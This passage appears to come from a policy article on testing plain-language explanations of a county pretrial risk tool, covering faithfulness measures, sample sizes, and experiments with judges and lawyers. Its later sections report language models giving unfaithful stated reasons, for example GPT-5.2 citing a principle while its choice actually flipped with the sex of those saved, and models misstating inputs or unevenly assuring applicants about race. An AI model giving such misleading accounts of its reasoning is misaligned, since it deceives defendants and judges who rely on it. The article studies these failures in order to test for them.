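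The tests below only require someone to enter altered records and read the results. US criminal risk tools are often closed to public review, according to *Efficiency vs. Equity*, a review of 56 studies (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026). If a vendor objects that its tool is a trade secret, it could install a copy on the county's server without handing over the source code, and an independent tester could sign a confidentiality agreement.

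The county has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends contracts with enforceable performance standards and provisions for audits, and advises agencies to find another vendor or reconsider using AI if a vendor refuses the required terms. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, a report by the research organisation RAND for the Council, also want defence counsel to have full access to AI tools that inform a court's decision. A lawyer could then correct a mistake in the record and rerun the tool to see whether the result changes.

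### 3. Explain the recommendation as well as the score

For a defendant with a score of 24, for example, the list includes a missed court date, a missing phone number, the person's age and a pending charge, but it doesn't show how close the score is to the cut-off. A better display would also show that without the missed court date, the score would be 17 and the tool would recommend release without conditions.

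Another defendant scores 12 but faces a charge of domestic violence, for which this county's rules always require a hearing. The score played no part in the recommendation to hold a hearing, so the display should name the rule. Giving four reasons for a score of 12 would only confuse people.

The software can check every statement about a changed record by rerunning the tool on that record before printing the statement. The statements also need clear wording, because the judges who saw counterfactuals for the PSA mistook them for facts about the defendant. "The record shows one missed court date. If that entry is wrong, the score is 17" may be harder to misread than a bare list of changes.

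### 4. Test the explanation against the tool

Testers first have to choose a measure of faithfulness, and the choice can decide the result. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined three published measures and proved that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Two of the measures are

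$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Here *s(x)* is the person's score and *R* is the set of inputs the explanation names. The first measure is how far the score drops without the named inputs, and a large drop is a good result. The second is how far it drops with only the named inputs, and a small drop is a good result. The third, infidelity, checks whether the shares in a feature attribution predict how far the score moves when inputs change.

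Suppose the county's tool starts at 10 points. It adds 20 if the record shows a missed court date, an open warrant or both, and 8 if there is no phone number. Someone with a missed court date, an open warrant and no phone number scores 38. The table compares an explanation that names only the missed court date with one that names only the missing phone number.

| Entry named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only this entry | Sufficiency |
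|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 38 | 0 | 30 | 8 |
| No phone number | 30 | 8 | 18 | 20 |

The phone number does better on comprehensiveness, because the warrant keeps the 20 points in place when the missed date is removed. The missed date does better on sufficiency, because it is enough by itself for a recommendation of supervision. SHAP would give the missed date 10 points, the warrant 10 and the phone number 8. Those shares would do worse on infidelity, because removing only the missed date leaves the score unchanged instead of lowering it by 10 points.

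Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight such measures in a common form and concluded that the measures give conflicting results because they are based on different interpretations of an explanation. A list of inputs can mean that the score depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. The researchers advise choosing a measure that suits the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules on what it must disclose. They also advise publishing the choice and the reasons for it.

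They tried this on a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed for explaining US credit denials. It uses Shapley values to compare the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile, and names the factors that account for the largest shares of the difference. A reference close to the line between approval and denial better suits the purpose of denial notices, but the bank's researchers had illustrated their method with a more favourable profile.

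There was still no settled way to treat joint effects. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit limits add 4 points to the model's internal score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between the two joint factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use is wrong, correcting it would remove all 4 points, but the applicant has no reason to check it because the notice doesn't mention it. Removing factors one at a time is not a general solution, because it misses penalties that either of two factors can trigger alone, such as the one for a missed date or a warrant.

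The county has good reason to make comprehensiveness the main test for lawyers who are looking for wrong entries. A missed date and its warrant often come from the same event, so one clerical error can create both. Testers should therefore also remove them together. Sufficiency suits the judge better because it shows whether the named entries alone would have led to the same recommendation. For SHAP's reference, the county could use people who scored just below the relevant cut-off.

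The county should fix its measures and pass marks before anyone sees results. The marks in this table are examples.

| Question | Test on past cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Do the named entries matter? | Remove the four named entries, then four random ones | The named entries lower the score more in 95% of cases |
| Are statements about changes true? | Rerun the tool with each stated change | The result is as stated in every case |
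| Are the reasons stable? | Repeat the explanation ten times per case | The same four entries every time in 95% of cases |
| Is the explanation equally faithful for different groups? | Compare the first result by race, sex and age | The 95% confidence interval for each difference stays within 5 points |

Comparing groups requires many cases. If the named entries pass the first test for 90 percent of people in both groups, 770 people per group would give an interval of about 3 points either side of the measured difference. A measured difference of up to 2 points would then pass. A small county might have to add cases from its neighbours, but testers don't need volunteers for this step.

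### 5. Check that readers understand it

Testers should ask readers about a particular case, because the PSA judges knew the correct definition and still misread a case. Readers could mark which statements are true of the defendant, say what the tool would recommend if one entry were wrong, and name a fact in the file that the tool ignored. A few people can first think aloud while they read, so the county can fix the display before testing a new group. If none of 30 readers in that group makes a certain mistake, up to about 10 percent of all readers might still make it.

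Satisfaction ratings can't replace these questions. In a puzzle experiment described in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people were about equally satisfied with any coherent explanation, but those given practical advice scored higher than those given placebos.

### 6. Run an experiment on closed cases

Judges decide past cases with the score alone, with the score and the real explanation, or with the score and a placebo that lists four random entries, so their decisions affect nobody. The county uses cases of people whom judges released without conditions, so supervision could not have changed the outcome. Suppose 15 percent of these people missed a court date. The experiment measures how many of that 15 percent the judges would have put under supervision. It also counts how many of the others they would have supervised unnecessarily, since a judge who supervises everyone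 catches everyone who missed a date.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) recommends testing with participants who can follow an explanation but cannot check the answer themselves, and with a model that makes enough mistakes for misplaced trust to matter. Judges who predict missed court dates meet the first condition. The county can check the second by counting how many true cases the tool scored below 20.

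The experiment should be large enough to detect serious harm. The fraud experiment was too small to show whether SHAP made analysts miss more fraud. To detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each arm needs about this many true cases:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

At the usual 5 percent significance level, the first *z* is 1.96. The second is 0.84 for 80 percent power, meaning the experiment would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 50 to 40 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 true cases. Only 15 percent of the cases are true ones, so each arm needs about 2,560 decisions, and the three arms together need about 7,700. At three minutes per decision, the work would take about 385 hours.

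This assumes that every decision is independent, but a strict judge is strict in many cases. If *k* people in an arm each decide *m* true cases, these are worth only as many independent ones as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

ρ measures how similar one person's decisions are to each other. If ρ is 0.05 and each arm has 40 people, each person needs about 18 true cases, which raises the total to about 4,700 decisions per arm. At the same ρ, no number of cases is enough with 19 or fewer people per arm, because the effective sample size, *n*_eff, can never exceed *k*/ρ, where *k* is the number of people per arm.

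Few counties have 40 judges, let alone 120. A county with too few can have each judge work in all three arms, in random order, so that differences in strictness between judges largely cancel out. The result then applies mainly to those judges, and seeing placebo explanations may make them distrust the real ones. Several counties could also run the experiment together.

Even a large experiment can miss small effects. Detecting a change of 2 percentage points, from 50 to 48 percent, would take about 65,000 decisions per arm. Past experiments suggest that any benefit of explanations is small, so a county is more likely to learn whether an explanation does serious harm than whether it helps a little.

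Another limit is that nobody knows which detained people would have missed court. Suppose judges detained 200 of 1,000 people and released the other 800, of whom 120 missed a court date. If all 1,000 had been released, anywhere from 12 to 32 percent could have missed one. An experiment on released people can help researchers learn about similar people, but it can't show whether an explanation improves decisions about those the judges considered most dangerous or least reliable.

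### 7. Plant errors and see who finds them

Testers can avoid the problem of unseen outcomes by planting errors, because they then know the right answer for every file. They copy closed files, change the names, and add one wrong entry to half of the copies. The entry might be a missed court date that belongs to someone with a similar name. Some errors should change the recommendation and others should not. Lawyers then review the files using the score and the record, with or without the explanation. Testers count the errors found, the correct entries that lawyers wrongly dispute, and the time taken.

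The test should include some wrong entries that don't appear in the list of four reasons. The list may help lawyers find the errors it includes but distract them from the others, and averaging the results for both kinds could hide this harm.

This experiment can be much smaller. If lawyers find 30 percent of errors without the explanation and 50 percent with it, the same formula gives 91 errors per arm. Adding as many files without errors brings the total to about 180 files per arm, or six each for 30 lawyers. At ten minutes per file, the two arms take about 60 hours together. The numbers would need to be somewhat higher because one lawyer's decisions tend to be similar, but a county that can afford only one experiment should probably choose this one.

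People who have been defendants should take part too. A defendant may know that he was in hospital on the day of a missed hearing, something his lawyer can't learn from the record. To give participants this kind of knowledge in a mock case, testers could have them read a short life history before comparing it with the file. Testers should never plant errors in live files, where a judge might act on them.

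### 8. Repeat after updates and publish the results

A new model, a different cut-off, a new data source or new explanation software can each make earlier test results invalid. After any such change, the county can rerun its stored cases and count how many recommendations and main reasons are different. It should repeat the tests with people if the display changes or if the number of different reasons exceeds a limit it set beforehand. For tools that influence pretrial release, the Council on Criminal Justice recommends a full reassessment every year and immediately after major updates.

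Between reassessments, staff can record every error that lawyers report and every recommendation that judges reject, with the reason. Once the explanation has passed tests on closed cases, the county could also randomly choose which real hearings receive it, as Dane County did with the PSA report.

The published results should include the tool's version, the measures and why the county chose them, the pass marks, and any failures. To save money, testers can run the computed tests first and stop if the explanation fails. A state court administration could also run one test on behalf of all the counties that use the same version of a tool, although local cut-offs and displays would still need checking.

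### When a language model writes the reasons

The county's vendor might offer to have a language model turn the list of four entries into a friendly letter. The score would still come from the original tool, but the letter could misstate the list. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained prediction models on four data sets about credit, employment and education. From each data set, they picked 100 people whom the model would have turned down or assigned to remedial classes. Five language models then explained each result using the three inputs that SHAP ranked as most important.

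The share of inputs correctly described as counting for or against the person ranged from 71 percent for the worst language model to 99 percent for the best. If the errors were independent, about 4 percent of the best model's letters and about 64 percent of the worst model's would have this wrong for at least one of the three inputs. In 86 percent of these errors, the letter presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Newer models may do better, but a vendor may prefer a small one because it is cheap.

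GPT-4o mini made reasonable-sounding mistakes about data on Saudi employees. One to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favour, but the model got this backwards in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, so the model correctly identified whether the most important input counted for or against a person in 37 percent of cases for women and 70 percent for men. Hiding people's sex from a language model would not prevent such errors, because they come from the other inputs.

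Information about sex or race can cause other problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best record on direction, assured 38 percent of non-white law school applicants but 12 percent of white ones that their gender or race had played no role. Letters with these assurances mentioned fewer of the applicant's other characteristics. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore recommend testing the letters separately from the tool, with the protected characteristic shown, hidden and swapped.

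Software can catch many errors before anyone reads the letter. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP results, and sends mismatches back for correction. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) also argues for a separate check, after a credit-risk system built in the recommended way failed a minimal test of faithfulness.

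A text can pass automatic checks and still be unfaithful to the evidence. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), fixed rules identified the causes of faults in industrial data, and language models only put the results into words. The texts passed all six automatic checks in 1,296 of 1,300 cases, but when the author read 50 of them, only 46 were faithful to the evidence. The county has only 40 possible entries, so it could write a standard sentence for each instead of using a language model.

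Fluent text can also make faulty data look normal. *Quality Without Usefulness* tested whether language models, not people, could spot unreliable forecasts of energy use. When the researchers corrupted the input data, the models noticed 30 percent of the unreliable forecasts without a written explanation and only 15 percent with one. The county should therefore use the finished letters when it plants errors for lawyers to find.

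### When a language model also makes the recommendation

Reasons are harder to check when the language model that gives them also recommends the decision, because there is no list from another method to compare them with. Atkinson and Casagrande report that language models are not used for criminal risk assessment in the United States. But the Council on Criminal Justice warns that staff may use general-purpose chatbots for case work without formal purchase or review, so a county needs rules for chatbots too.

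Stated reasons contain some real information about what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, with and without its stated reasons. The researchers measured

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with reasons} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

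An increase from 70 to 76 percent would be a gain of 0.2, a fifth of the possible 30-point improvement. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own reasons were more informative than those written by another model that had given the same answer. However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predicting models.

GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations. The researchers asked it whether a car should swerve if that would save four men but kill four women. It answered that the car should drive straight on, and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it answered that the car should swerve.

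A tester can look for such hidden causes by adding one fact to a file, then checking whether the result changes and whether the stated reasons mention that fact. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the word "secretly" changes a model's judgement of someone who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If the stated reason doesn't mention secrecy, it leaves out something that changed the result. The county could run the same test by adding that a defendant needs an interpreter.

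Testers can also add a fact that the model listed as missing. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between short profiles and name something that a rejected profile lacked. In one group of three models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. A second group showed no clear difference. In another run, even irrelevant sentences had more effect when added to the rejected profile than when added to one the model hadn't mentioned. If a model recommends supervision and gives the lack of a named employer as its reason, the tester should therefore add an employer to one copy of the file and an irrelevant sentence to another.

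Some researchers compare the reasons a language model states with SHAP's results. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats a mismatch as a warning against deployment. This is sensible, but a mismatch doesn't prove the stated reason false, because the share SHAP gives each input depends on the reference chosen. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) made a similar comparison for bankruptcy, loan repayment and expiring licences. The four small models it tested ranked a case with the outcome above one without it only 53 to 64 percent of the time on average. With predictions this poor, even faithful reasons would be a poor basis for a decision.

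### Language models in place of human testers

Language models could make tests with people much cheaper if they reacted to explanations as people do. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran adapted versions of five published experiments on 14 models and compared the results with those of the human participants. The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 would be an identical order.

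That is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five experiments compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six orders, and half of those have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the human order, so a random order would score that well half the time. Agreement also varied by task. Two Claude models matched the human order exactly in an experiment on how people rely on AI advice, but had a correlation of −0.5 in one where people used explanations to improve a model. Kenny and colleagues present the method as an addition to tests with people, not a replacement.

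The county could use a language model to help find confusing sentences in early drafts. The model should not decide whether the explanation passes the tests with judges, lawyers and defendants, because it reads all 40 entries in a second and so can't show what a lawyer will notice in ten minutes.

### How the procedure compares with current guidance

The Council on Criminal Justice's framework is advisory, but it covers many of the same topics. The county's tool would count as a substantial risk under the framework because it influences pretrial release. For such tools, the framework recommends validation by experts who work for neither the vendor nor the agency, a pilot with success criteria set beforehand, and published results. It also recommends that people be able to challenge decisions influenced by AI and get meaningful information about how AI was used in their case.

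If a tool is complex or opaque, the framework also calls for the vendor to give plain-language reasons in each case. Its main text includes no separate test of whether those reasons match how the tool works or help anyone find a mistake. An agency could complete every checklist in the main text even if an explanation named the wrong entries. Warren and colleagues recommend auditing a tool throughout its life and training professionals to challenge its recommendations, but such training is of little use to a judge who receives false reasons.

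US credit rules are stricter about faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the official interpretation of Regulation B requires lenders to name factors they "actually considered or scored" and forbids them to leave out a principal reason. But it doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons, so two lenders could use conflicting measures of faithfulness and both believe they comply.

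A county can set its own measures and pass marks without waiting for a standard to settle them. It can write them into the contract as performance standards, with a right to end the contract if the explanation fails to meet them after an update.
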